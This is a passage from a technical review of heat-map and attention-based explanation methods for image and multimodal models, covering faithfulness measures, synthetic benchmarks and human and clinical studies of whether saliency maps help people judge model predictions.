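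These tests support the ranking as a whole but not each path. Like attention rollout, VTRACE multiplies weights that are never negative, so it cannot represent a token lowering the probability of a later one. A long path can also have a large weight even if the information from the cap was lost along the way. Checking a path would require changing the cap, letting the model write its reasoning again and seeing whether "badge" disappears.

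### Raw attention in multimodal models

Many tools still display attention weights directly. In multimodal models, much of that attention falls on sinks, tokens that receive large weights whatever the text is about. *AnswerMap* (2026) uses this finding from *See What You Are Told* (2025) to explain why attention maps stay nearly the same when the question changes.

*AnswerMap* compares attention with a map that requires no access to the model's internals. The method cuts an image into eight rows and eight columns, shows the model each strip separately, and asks whether it contains the object. Each cell's value is the probability of "yes" for its row multiplied by the probability of "yes" for its column. If the image contains two such objects, the map also assigns high values to the empty cells where one object's row crosses the other's column.

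In one test, Qwen3-VL-4B pointed at an object, and the score was the probability that a map ranked the cell the model chose above a random one. The other test removed the eighth of the image that the map selected and counted how many correct answers to questions about text in photographs changed.

| | Agreement with the model's pointing (AUC) | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| AnswerMap | 0.82 | 53% |
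| Occlusion | 0.65 | 49% |
| Token activation map | 0.69 | 33% |
| TransMM | 0.66 | 37% |
| Attention, best layer | 0.38 | 19% |
| Random map or region | 0.49 | 8% |

The pointing test favours AnswerMap, which also prompts the model for an object's location. On the removal test, which is fairer, attention did better than random regions but far worse than the alternatives. On a second set of questions, about objects and their relations, attention was no better than random. Pointing results also vary by model. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the best attention layer had an AUC of 0.63, which is above chance.

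*Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, July 2026) tested attention in medical imaging, where a misleading map could do harm. The study used 637 chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes around findings. It averaged the attention of MedGemma-4B, a medical multimodal model, over all heads in the middle layers and kept the brightest tenth of the map.

| Position of the box | Attention coverage |
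|---|---|
| Radiologist's box | 0.037 |
| Shifted box | 0.042 |
| Random box of another size | 0.048 |
| Random box far away | 0.052 |

The true finding received less attention than randomly placed boxes. The 95% interval for the true box runs from 0.031 to 0.044, so its difference from the shifted box is within the margin of error.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded the effect on the answer. The rank correlation between attention and this effect was −0.10 for MedGemma and −0.12 for Qwen3-VL-8B. It was +0.14 for LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, but that model gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so there was hardly any effect to measure. Integrated gradients and attention rollout also correlated negatively with the size of the effect in MedGemma, so the problem extends beyond raw attention.

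As a control, they ran Grad-CAM on two classifiers trained on chest X-rays. Both classifiers' maps matched the radiologists' outlines clearly better than shuffled maps did, so the localisation tests can detect a map that locates findings. But the controls used 643 images from a different collection, where the classifiers' maps and attention differed less. The brightest point fell inside the outline for 37.5% of images with one of the classifiers, a DenseNet, and for 42.9% with the attention of a fine-tuned MedGemma. Attention can therefore locate findings about as well as a classifier's map in one setting and miss them in another, so a plausible example from one collection doesn't show that attention will be reliable on the next.

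Averaging over heads may hide the useful ones. In a paper on visual grounding, Seil Kang, Jinyeong Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a few heads locate the object a text refers to. According to Gröpl and colleagues, this line of work can select heads by how concentrated their maps are, but the right heads and layers differ from model to model. A head that locates an object also may not affect the answer. The explainer of Kang, Han and colleagues offers better evidence about what affects the answer. With a learned weight for each head, it predicted the effects of actual removals much better than plain attention did.

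Faithfulness also varies from one image to the next, according to *Visual Attention Faithfulness in Vision-Language Models Is Heterogeneous* (2026). *AnswerMap* summarises the finding as follows: the model often attends to several regions, none of which is necessary by itself. Covering one patch at a time would then make attention look less faithful than it is, as with the two polar bears. This may explain some of the negative correlations in the X-ray study.

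## Measuring whether a heat map is faithful

Nobody knows which pixels a classifier's decision depended on in an ordinary photograph, so there is no known correct heat map to compare against. Every measure of faithfulness instead compares the map with a substitute, such as the outline of the object or the effect of removing pixels. Randomization tests can rule out maps that don't depend on the model, but they don't show whether the remaining maps highlight the right pixels.

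### Overlap with the object

The oldest substitute for measuring faithfulness directly is to compare the map with a person's annotation of the object. Localisation error compares a box drawn around the map's bright region with the annotated box. In the pointing game, a map scores a hit if its brightest pixel lies inside the annotated object. Intersection over union divides the area that the bright region and the object share by the total area they cover.

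All three assume that the model uses the object, so a faithful map of the snow detector would fail. Real classifiers often rely on the surroundings too. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) cites some that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and that reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. Intersection over union also assumes that the model uses the whole object. If a classifier recognises bears by their heads, a map that covers the whole bear will score higher than one that covers only the head.

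Tests of overlap and faithfulness can also give different results in practice. *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary classifiers with networks trained to give similar internal vectors to images of the same class. Grad-CAM maps for the latter tended to do better on faithfulness tests, but the results for overlap with the object were inconclusive.

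### Deletion and insertion

Another proxy for faithfulness is how the classifier responds to edited images. A deletion test removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the brightest in the map, and plots the class probability after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so the area under the curve should be small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a faithful map should produce a large area.

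Suppose a classifier looks at four white pixels, each with a value of 1, and computes the class probability as

$$P = 0.1 + 0.6\max(a, b) + 0.2c$$

Pixels $a$ and $b$ contain the same evidence, $c$ adds a little more and $d$ has no effect. Removing a pixel sets it to 0. Three maps that rank the pixels differently give these results:

| Order of pixels | Probability during deletion | Area | Probability during insertion | Area |
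|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c, d$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.70 |
| $a, c, b, d$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.75 |
| $d, c, b, a$ | 0.9, 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.45 |

Both tests rank the last order worst, but they rank different orders best. Deletion favours removing $a$ and $b$ together, because the probability falls sharply only when both copies are gone. Insertion favours restoring $c$ before $b$, because one copy is enough. Deletion roughly tests for Dabkowski and Gal's destroying region and insertion for their sufficient region, so no ranking of these pixels can be best on both.

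Both tests also assume that the edited image resembles the training images. Suppose now that a black $d$ looks like a hole, which never occurred in the training images, and halves the probability whatever the other pixels are. Removing $d$ first then gives an area of 0.38, compared with 0.44 for the order $a, b, c, d$, so the best score goes to a map that ranks an irrelevant pixel first.

### What replaces a removed pixel

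Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, measured how much the replacement matters. They compared three ways of removing pixels. The first sets them to zero. The second, based on a method called ROAD (remove and debias), fills them in from their neighbours and adds a little noise. The third is their own, adversarial information masking. It makes a copy of the image and takes ten gradient steps that raise the classifier's error, keeping every change within a limit. They set the limit so that the complete copy reduces accuracy to about chance. To "remove" a pixel, they replace it with the same pixel from this copy:

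$$x' = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot x^{\text{adv}}$$

where $M$ is 1 for the pixels to remove and 0 elsewhere.

They tested three convolutional networks on ImageNet, pet photographs and brain scans. For each map, they removed up to half of the pixels, starting with the highest-ranked, and then repeated the test starting with the lowest-ranked. The first three columns of this table show the average fall in accuracy when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first, as a share of the fall when every pixel is removed. The last column shows the average gap in accuracy between the two orders for adversarial replacement, on the same scale.

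| | Fall, zero | Fall, neighbours | Fall, adversarial | Gap, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.762 | 0.800 | 0.724 | 0.533 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.843 | 0.702 | 0.672 | 0.396 |
| Gradient saliency map | 0.826 | 0.713 | 0.667 | 0.362 |
| Random map | 0.763 | 0.535 | 0.527 | 0.000 |

When removed pixels are set to zero, a random map does as well as Grad-CAM, and the gradient does better than both. A likely reason is that random maps and gradient maps scatter their highest-ranked pixels, so removing them leaves holes all over the photograph, while Grad-CAM removes one connected region and leaves the rest intact. With either of the other replacements, Grad-CAM does better than the gradient, and the random map falls far behind.

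Scattered holes do the same damage whether the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels are removed first, so a method that gains from them in one order loses in the other. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the two orders gave largely opposite rankings of the methods when removed pixels were set to zero, with a rank correlation of −0.62. The correlation was 0.76 when neighbouring pixels replaced the removed ones and 0.49 when adversarial pixels did.

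For images, comparing both orders removes much of the distortion. With all three replacements, the gap was close to zero for random maps and larger for Grad-CAM than for the gradient. Hsieh and colleagues make a stronger case for their method on sound recordings and brain signals, where setting values to zero sometimes gave even random maps a clear gap.

Adversarial replacement measures which pixels can mislead the classifier when deliberately altered. It assumes that these are also the pixels the classifier normally relies on, which may not be true.

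### Retraining after removal

ROAR (remove and retrain), proposed by Hooker and colleagues in 2019, addresses the classifier's response to unfamiliar holes by training a new classifier on images that contain them. The tester removes the highest-ranked pixels from every training image, fills the holes with the average colour and trains a new network on the result. If accuracy falls further than it does after removing random pixels, the map ranks informative pixels highly. Every saliency method and every fraction of removed pixels requires another round of training.

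The new network also differs from the one that the map explains. Suppose the original classifier detects polar bears only by the snow. A faithful map marks the snow, and the tester removes it from every image. The new network learns to recognise the bears instead and is as accurate as before, so the faithful map appears to have marked nothing important. Removing pixels can also add a new clue. If a map outlines each bear exactly, removing the marked pixels leaves a bear-shaped hole, and the new network can learn to recognise that shape.

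ROAR measures whether the marked pixels contain information that the rest of the image lacks. This is useful to know about a dataset, but Arras and colleagues object that conclusions drawn from a retrained model can mislead people about the model in use.

### Images with a planted answer

Researchers can avoid editing and retraining by making images in which they decide what matters. For CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues used computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface, and questions such as what colour the small cube is. The question determines which object matters, so different questions about the same picture should produce different maps. The test set has 10,000 images, 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 questions that are more complex. One of their two measures is the share of a map's total relevance that falls on the target object.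 If the target covers K pixels, the other measure counts how many of the map's K top-ranked pixels lie on it.

The grey surface contains no information about the answer, which removes the main objection to overlap measures. But the planted answer is based on the task, and a network may solve the task in another way. It may have to compare several objects to find the small cube, so some of the relevance assigned to the other objects could be correct.

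In *AGOP as Explanation*, Katakam (2026) tested the gradient saliency map and several later methods on 8-by-8-pixel images, each containing a four-pixel T or L shape. In the first task, the shape is always in the same place and brightens the background. In the second, its place is also fixed, but it multiplies the background, which is random. In the third, its position and rotation vary. The table gives the share of hits in the pointing game.

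| | Added | Multiplied | Moved and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| One map for all images | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Random map | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Integrated gradients were nearly perfect on one task and close to chance on another. Grad-CAM failed because the network's last feature maps had only 3 by 3 cells, so its failure is weak evidence about how useful it is for large photographs.

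The fifth row gives the results for a single map, which Katakam made by averaging the squared derivatives over the training images and then used for every test image. It scored highest on the second task because the planted shape was in the same position in every image. A benchmark with fixed positions can therefore give the highest score to a map that does not depend on the image it is supposed to explain.

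Deletion scores did not reflect most of these differences. On the second task, the gradient found the shape in 30% of images and integrated gradients found it in 10%, but their areas under the deletion curve were nearly the same, at 0.462 and 0.460.

Katakam also fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to judge whether metal or rubber objects dominated a CLEVR-XAI scene. The gradient and a random map had identical scores to three decimals on both deletion and insertion. Even the two overlap measures ranked the maps differently. In the pointing game, the gradient scored 0.282, the random map 0.158 and SmoothGrad 0.108. By intersection over union, SmoothGrad was best at 0.179, and the gradient (0.124) was slightly below the random map (0.130).

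### Worthless maps that score well

Another way to test a measure is to give it an obviously useless map. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, made one by setting every pixel to 0.5 except one at 0 and one at 1. They scored this map on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with four networks.

One widely used measure, Average Drop, multiplies the photograph by the map and records how far the class probability falls. A useless map with the value 0.5 everywhere scored about as well as real maps, because it only halves the brightness, which has little effect on many classifiers. A map of all ones would get a perfect score, since it leaves the photograph unchanged.

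A composite measure called ADCC should prevent this by also requiring maps to be compact and consistent:

$$\mathrm{ADCC} = 3\left(\frac{1}{\text{coherency}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{complexity}} + \frac{1}{1 - \text{drop}}\right)^{-1}$$

Complexity is the map's average brightness, which is 0.5 here. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map for the masked photograph, which is 1 because the useless map is always the same. If halving the photograph's brightness left the probability unchanged, the score would be $3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75$ out of 1. In the experiment, the useless map again scored about as well as real ones.

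Domeniconi and colleagues replaced the drop term with a ROAD score, which compares the effects of removing the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, and called the new composite ARCC. A map without a meaningful ranking gets a ROAD score near zero, which lowers its ARCC score. Unlike ROAD alone, ARCC also responds to a map's brightness. When they raised one map's values to the power of 1/8, which brightens faint areas without changing the pixel ranking, ROAD stayed at 0.71 and ARCC fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

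To test which measure best reflects whether a map is correct, researchers placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded *Where's Waldo?* pictures. The backgrounds had the same distribution for every class, so only the shape could indicate the label. The networks reached about 99% accuracy. Across ten saliency methods, ARCC correlated best with how closely the maps matched the shapes, and Average Drop correlated worst. On a second synthetic dataset, of birds with removable parts, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well.

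The first result may partly reflect the dataset, because many of the shapes are small and ARCC gives compact maps higher scores. If a classifier relied on snow across a whole photograph, a faithful map would be large, and ARCC would score it lower for its size.

### Striking features and informative ones

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested the common assumption that a classifier relies on a watermark if the heat map highlights it. They used photographs of 4,800 cats and 4,800 dogs. One group of networks trained on photographs in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats were partly covered by a translucent watermark. For a second group, the watermark appeared on half of each class, so it gave no information about the label. A third group trained on images without watermarks.

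The first group learned the spurious cue. Its AUC for telling dogs from cats was 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of watermarks, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. The second group's AUC was 0.89 in both cases.

Clark and colleagues then made maps with five methods: DeconvNet, integrated gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. They divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average for the whole image. In all three groups, this ratio was about 1 for test images without the watermark and about 2 for images with it. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether a network came from the first or the second group explained only 2% to 3%, although the difference was in the expected direction. An edge detector that ignores the network also highlighted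 the watermark.

Part of this behaviour may be faithful. The third group's AUC fell from 0.90 without watermarks to 0.87 when half the images had one, so the watermark affected those networks though they had never learned to associate it with a class. A feature can change the output without being informative about the label. This doesn't justify the similarity between the first two groups, which depended on the watermark to very different degrees.

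The pixel encoding explains another part of the results. When Clark and colleagues inverted the encoding so that bright pixels had low values, Gradient SHAP and one version of relevance propagation gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark. Methods that multiply by the pixel value behave this way, as the example of the black ball on a white background showed. The plain gradient was not among the five methods tested, so the experiment doesn't show how well it would have separated the groups.

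### Matching the measure to the question

A map can also fail a test because the test was designed for a different question. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) distinguish "Why a sports car?" from "Why a sports car and not a convertible?" and from questions about groups, such as "Why a car and not a truck?" Wheels support both "sports car" and "convertible", so a map for the second question should leave them dark. A deletion test on the probability of "sports car" would penalise the map for this.

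They propose four measures, one for each type of comparison they consider. For two classes, the tester removes the regions that favour the rival $B$ over the predicted class $A$, and averages the lead that $A$ has as the removed fraction $\alpha$ grows from 10% to 90%:

$$\text{average over } \alpha \text{ of } \big[P_A(x_\alpha) - P_B(x_\alpha)\big]$$

This formula can give a high score to a map that marks only irrelevant pixels. If $A$ starts at 0.8 and $B$ at 0.1, such a map leaves $A$'s lead at 0.7. Elisha and colleagues compared ten methods but no random map, so their results don't show how much of a score comes from this initial lead.

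Their argument is stronger than their evidence. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all four measures ranked the five methods in the same order: iterated integrated attributions, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, SHAP and integrated gradients. If answering the questions really required different maps, at least some of the rankings should differ. Three of the paper's four authors also helped develop the winning method. When it came only third on an older contrastive measure, they took this as a sign that the measure was flawed.

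### How the plain gradient compares

The disagreement between measures is clearest in the benchmark by Kowsar and colleagues. On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM was the best of eleven methods by insertion, with an area of 0.630, and the worst by deletion, with an area of 0.165. Guided integrated gradients ranked first by deletion but only seventh by insertion. The plain gradient ranked tenth on both.

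Averaged over ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, the gradient method ranked second on a ResNet-50, seventh on a vision transformer and sixth on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. SmoothGrad ranked first on the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the vision transformer and occlusion on CLIP, so a method's rank on one network is a poor guide to its rank on another.

The gradient's second place is weak evidence in its favour. On two of the medical datasets, the ResNet-50 assigned nearly every test image to the same class, so there was little to explain. Two of the six measures are defined differently but have identical values throughout the detailed ImageNet results, so one measure is counted twice. The average ranks for ImageNet also differ between the main paper and its supplement. For example, Grad-CAM's average rank is 2.67 in the main paper and 4.50 in the supplement.

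A further measure, infidelity, put the gradient at a disadvantage. It adds random noise $e$ to the image and checks how well the map $g$ predicts the change in the output:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(e^\top g - (f(x) - f(x - e))\big)^2\right]$$

For small enough noise, the gradient's prediction should be almost perfect. But Kowsar and colleagues rescaled every map to a 0–1 range before scoring it, which discards the signs and sizes needed for that prediction. The gradient ranked tenth of eleven methods on ImageNet with the ResNet-50, and all eleven scores were between 0.075 and 0.090.

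The sixth measure, sensitivity, is how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. A method that produced the same map for every image would get a perfect score. A change in the map may also be correct if the prediction has changed, so Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, compare maps only when the prediction stays the same.

The plain gradient usually beats a random map when the test handles removed pixels carefully. On the multiplied shapes, it found the answer three times as often as integrated gradients. But on ImageNet with a ResNet-50, Grad-CAM beat the plain gradient on every measure Kowsar and colleagues used except deletion and sensitivity. In Hsieh and colleagues' image tests, Grad-CAM did worse than the gradient only when they removed the highest-ranked pixels first and set them to zero.

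## What people can do with heat maps

A heat map can be faithful to the model without helping the person looking at it. If a classifier confuses two similar species of fox, a faithful map may highlight the fox's face whichever species the classifier chose, so the user learns nothing about the mistake. People can also trust a map that isn't faithful. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, found that people trusted maps from guided backpropagation about as much as maps from Grad-CAM, although guided backpropagation hardly responds to the layers that determine the class.

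Researchers have to give people a task and score the results to find out whether maps are useful. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 such experiments in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Of the 47 with a no-map condition, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect. The figures total more than 100% because one experiment can have several outcomes, and Müller cautions against reading much into them. The clearer pattern is that maps helped people judge a model more often than they helped people classify images themselves.

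### Predicting the model's answer

Selvaraju and colleagues first tested whether people can tell which class a map is for. They chose photographs with objects from exactly two classes, made a map for one of the classes and asked 43 paid online workers which one it showed. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give 50%, so guided backpropagation did no better than chance. But the task does not involve the classifier's decision, so a program that ignored the classifier and outlined the right object would have scored close to 100%.

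Predicting what a classifier will do with a new image is harder and more useful. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a VGG-16 would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar ones from the training data and learned whether the network had been right about them. Half of the participants also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps for these 12 examples, but nobody saw a map for the new photograph.

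Participants with maps predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. The network was wrong on eight of the 14 photographs, so someone who predicted a mistake every time would have scored 57.1%.

Participants overestimated the network, predicting that it would be right 67.3% of the time when it was right on only 42.9% of the photographs. Across both groups, their predictions were correct in 79.4% of cases when the network found the animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that wasn't there, and 36.7% when it missed one. The paper's conclusion gives higher figures for the two kinds of mistake, 49.2% and 43.8%, possibly because they cover only the participants who saw maps.

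The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network used. Among those who had maps, 83.9% of the features listed were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 54.6% among those without maps, who more often mentioned general properties such as the background or the colour.

Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest several reasons why noticing these features helped so little with prediction. A map doesn't show how far the score would fall if the ears were hidden, or whether the ears matter less when the legs are visible. The same feature may also look different in the next photograph. Contrast and lighting can affect the network too, but they have no location for a map to highlight. When the network missed an animal, the map showed very little, because a map cannot highlight absent evidence.

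Kares and colleagues compared Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and LIME. Each of their 166 participants, all graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps from only one of the three methods. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants studied three photographs with maps, estimated how accurate a ResNet-50 was on the class, and predicted which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

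| | Average error of the accuracy estimate | Wrong judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
| Guided backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM led to significantly better accuracy estimates than either alternative, but for single photographs it significantly outperformed only LIME. Trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the methods, so asking people how they liked the maps would not have revealed which method helped most. Automatic measures would not have revealed this either, since guided backpropagation came first on four of the seven that the researchers calculated.

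The experiment had no group without maps, so it cannot show that any of the methods helped. A standard ResNet-50 classifies about three quarters of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the photographs in the experiment were typical, someone who answered "correct" every time would have scored higher than all three groups.

Heat maps seem to help people predict a model's answer only when it is enough to know which parts of the image the model used. Müller describes three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022) in which participants predicted a classifier's answers. Maps helped when the classifier relied on a biased cue, and when it distinguished two similar kinds of leaf by features that people could learn to see. They did not help when the classifier often mixed up two similar species of fox, because the maps for right and wrong answers looked almost the same.

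### Choosing the better model

Selvaraju and colleagues also tested whether people can tell from maps which of two networks is more reliable. They compared VGG-16, which had an average precision of 79.09%, with the older AlexNet, which had 69.20% on the same photographs. They chose only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so that workers couldn't judge the networks by their accuracy. They showed 54 workers a map from each network and asked them to rate the networks' relative reliability from −2 (AlexNet clearly more reliable) to 2 (VGG-16 clearly more reliable). The average rating was 1.27 with guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation.

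The workers identified the better network from the maps. But the effect was mostly present with guided backpropagation alone, even though that method is insensitive to the class. The workers may have preferred the network with the better-looking maps, which happened to be the more accurate one. The experiment used only one pair of networks, so it cannot rule this out.

In the study by Bhusal and colleagues, by contrast, the less accurate classifier had the cleaner maps, and graduate students in the study trusted it more. The students also rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, but they never had to predict a decision or find a mistake. Such ratings measure how convincing people find a map, and a convincing map can lead them to choose the worse model.

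### Noticing the model's errors

People often have to decide whether to accept a single prediction shown with a heat map. Müller found that maps can make people agree with a model more often without making them more accurate. In several experiments, people with maps accepted wrong predictions. Cau and colleagues (2023) found in another experiment that maps increased agreement when the model was uncertain and reduced it when the model was confident, the opposite of what users need.

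Better maps do not necessarily help people spot a classifier's mistakes. Müller cites an experiment in which well-placed, easily interpreted maps led people to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. If a classifier mistakes a husky for a wolf because of the animal's face, a faithful map highlights the face, just as it would for a real wolf. People can spot the mistake from the map only if the classifier used something obviously irrelevant, such as the snow.

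This may explain a pattern in the review. Maps helped people judge the model mostly when its predictions were wrong, especially because of biased data, but helped people classify images themselves only when the model was right. A highlighted region directs attention to useful features when the model is right, but can direct it to the wrong ones when the model is wrong.

### Heat maps for medical images

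Medical researchers first asked whether maps mark the same areas as doctors do. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven methods with radiologists on ten findings. All seven located the findings less accurately than the radiologists did, and for Grad-CAM the gap was widest when a finding was small or had a complex shape. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-led the study, concluded that "saliency maps are not yet reliable enough to validate individual clinical decisions", according to The Decoder's *Clinical AI*. The team suspected that part of the inaccuracy came from enlarging maps of 14 by 14 cells to fit images about 2,000 pixels wide.

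A heat map can mark the right area even when the diagnosis is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, checked 1,528 integrated gradients maps from three networks on VinDr-CXR, a set of Vietnamese chest X-rays on which radiologists had drawn boxes. Even for correct predictions, at most 15.3% of the maps' total attribution fell inside the boxes. When a network named the wrong finding, its map still highlighted abnormal areas more than expected by chance. For one network, the maps highlighted 51.4% of the findings it missed. Zain and colleagues conclude that reviewers should not treat overlap with a radiologist's box as evidence of a correct diagnosis. Their audit used one dataset and left out three important findings, including collapsed lungs.

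Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested directly whether maps can warn of errors. They trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then evaluated them there, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. They summarised each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total that falls on the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

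If 90% of the map's total falls on a chest that covers 60% of the image, $E$ is 1.5. A low value might mean the network relied on a label or the edge of the image.

The researchers then compared how well $E$ and the network's confidence separated correct reports of a finding from false alarms. They calculated confidence from how far the network's score was above the threshold for reporting the finding. The table gives the AUC for one of the networks, a DenseNet-121. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

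| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

The map gave clear information about errors only in Hanoi, and less than confidence did. An error detector that combined the two did no better than confidence alone. At the NIH, predictions with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector learned to treat concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, such predictions were more often right, and adding the map lowered the detector's AUC by 0.023. Much of this reversal probably came from the different mix of findings at each hospital. Across both networks and all sites, the data rule out an AUC gain of more than 0.011 from a combined detector tuned at the NIH.

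This is probably because a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence, which usually lies in the chest. However, Chapagai and colleagues tested only one summary of each map, and no radiologists looked at the maps. A person might notice a highlighted pacemaker or rib that $E$ counts as part of the chest.

Studies with doctors do not show much benefit either. A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found that doctors generally rate heat maps well in questionnaires. But in one experiment it describes, 35 neurosurgeons had a diagnostic accuracy of 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. Of the decisions the neurosurgeons changed because of explanations, 31% changed for the worse.

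*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. But they were seeing the images for the second time, which could have improved both accuracy and speed even if the maps did not help. A second group that read the images twice without maps would have separated the two effects.

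Doctors may also disagree about what a highlighted area shows. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, radiologists described areas of lung scans that were important to a cancer detection model's output. They agreed on the main label for only 12% of the areas.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

Müller found that heat maps helped most consistently in experiments on detecting bias, the use that first motivated them. In an early success, Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 pictures of each from an image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but reached only 82% accuracy on a separate test set. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the network had labelled several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. In the training pictures, 78%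 of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women.

The researchers added pictures of male nurses and female doctors while keeping the number of pictures per class the same. After retraining, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set, and in the published examples the maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. The improvement supports their diagnosis but doesn't show that the maps were necessary, since counting the men and women among the misclassified people could have led to the same idea. A highlighted face alone also doesn't show that the model used gender. The researchers had to infer this and check it against the mistakes and the training data.

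This cue was relatively easy to find because nearly every picture contained a face. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cues that appear in only some images. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, assess knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training data for one class, so that the network learned to rely on it.

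When an image contained the tag, the maps of these networks usually highlighted it. But so did the maps of networks that ignored the tag. The researchers compared gradient maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag, using SSIM, for which 1 is a perfect match:

| | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Network that ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

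For the dog photographs, the maps of the network that did not depend on the cue matched the ideal slightly better. As in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiment, a highlighted cue is weak evidence that the network depends on it. The background blur was hard to detect by any method, even for someone who knew about it, because a map cannot show whether a highlighted background matters for its content or its sharpness.

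Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They warned some participants that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue. For classifiers that did rely on one, the median rating was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not participants had been warned. The median was 2 only among people who had been warned and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names.

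Müller counts this result as a benefit of the maps because they made people less willing to recommend a faulty classifier. Adebayo and colleagues count it as a failure because a rating of 3 is not a rejection. Both readings fit the data. The maps raised some doubt, but a hospital or company deciding whether to use a model would need more than that.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the broader pessimism and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown cues. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as detection. A statistical comparison may distinguish a faulty network's maps from a sound one's, but someone inspecting a new model usually has no sound version to compare it with and may not recognise the difference by eye.

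The hospital tag is easier to find with heat maps if the inspector already suspects it. They can then choose images that contain the tag and make maps for the class it accompanies, as Adebayo and colleagues recommend. Without that suspicion, they have to come across the tag by chance. If 1% of the images have it, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen images include none, in which case no map of those images can highlight it. Even if the tag does appear, the inspector must recognise it as a problem among many other bright areas.

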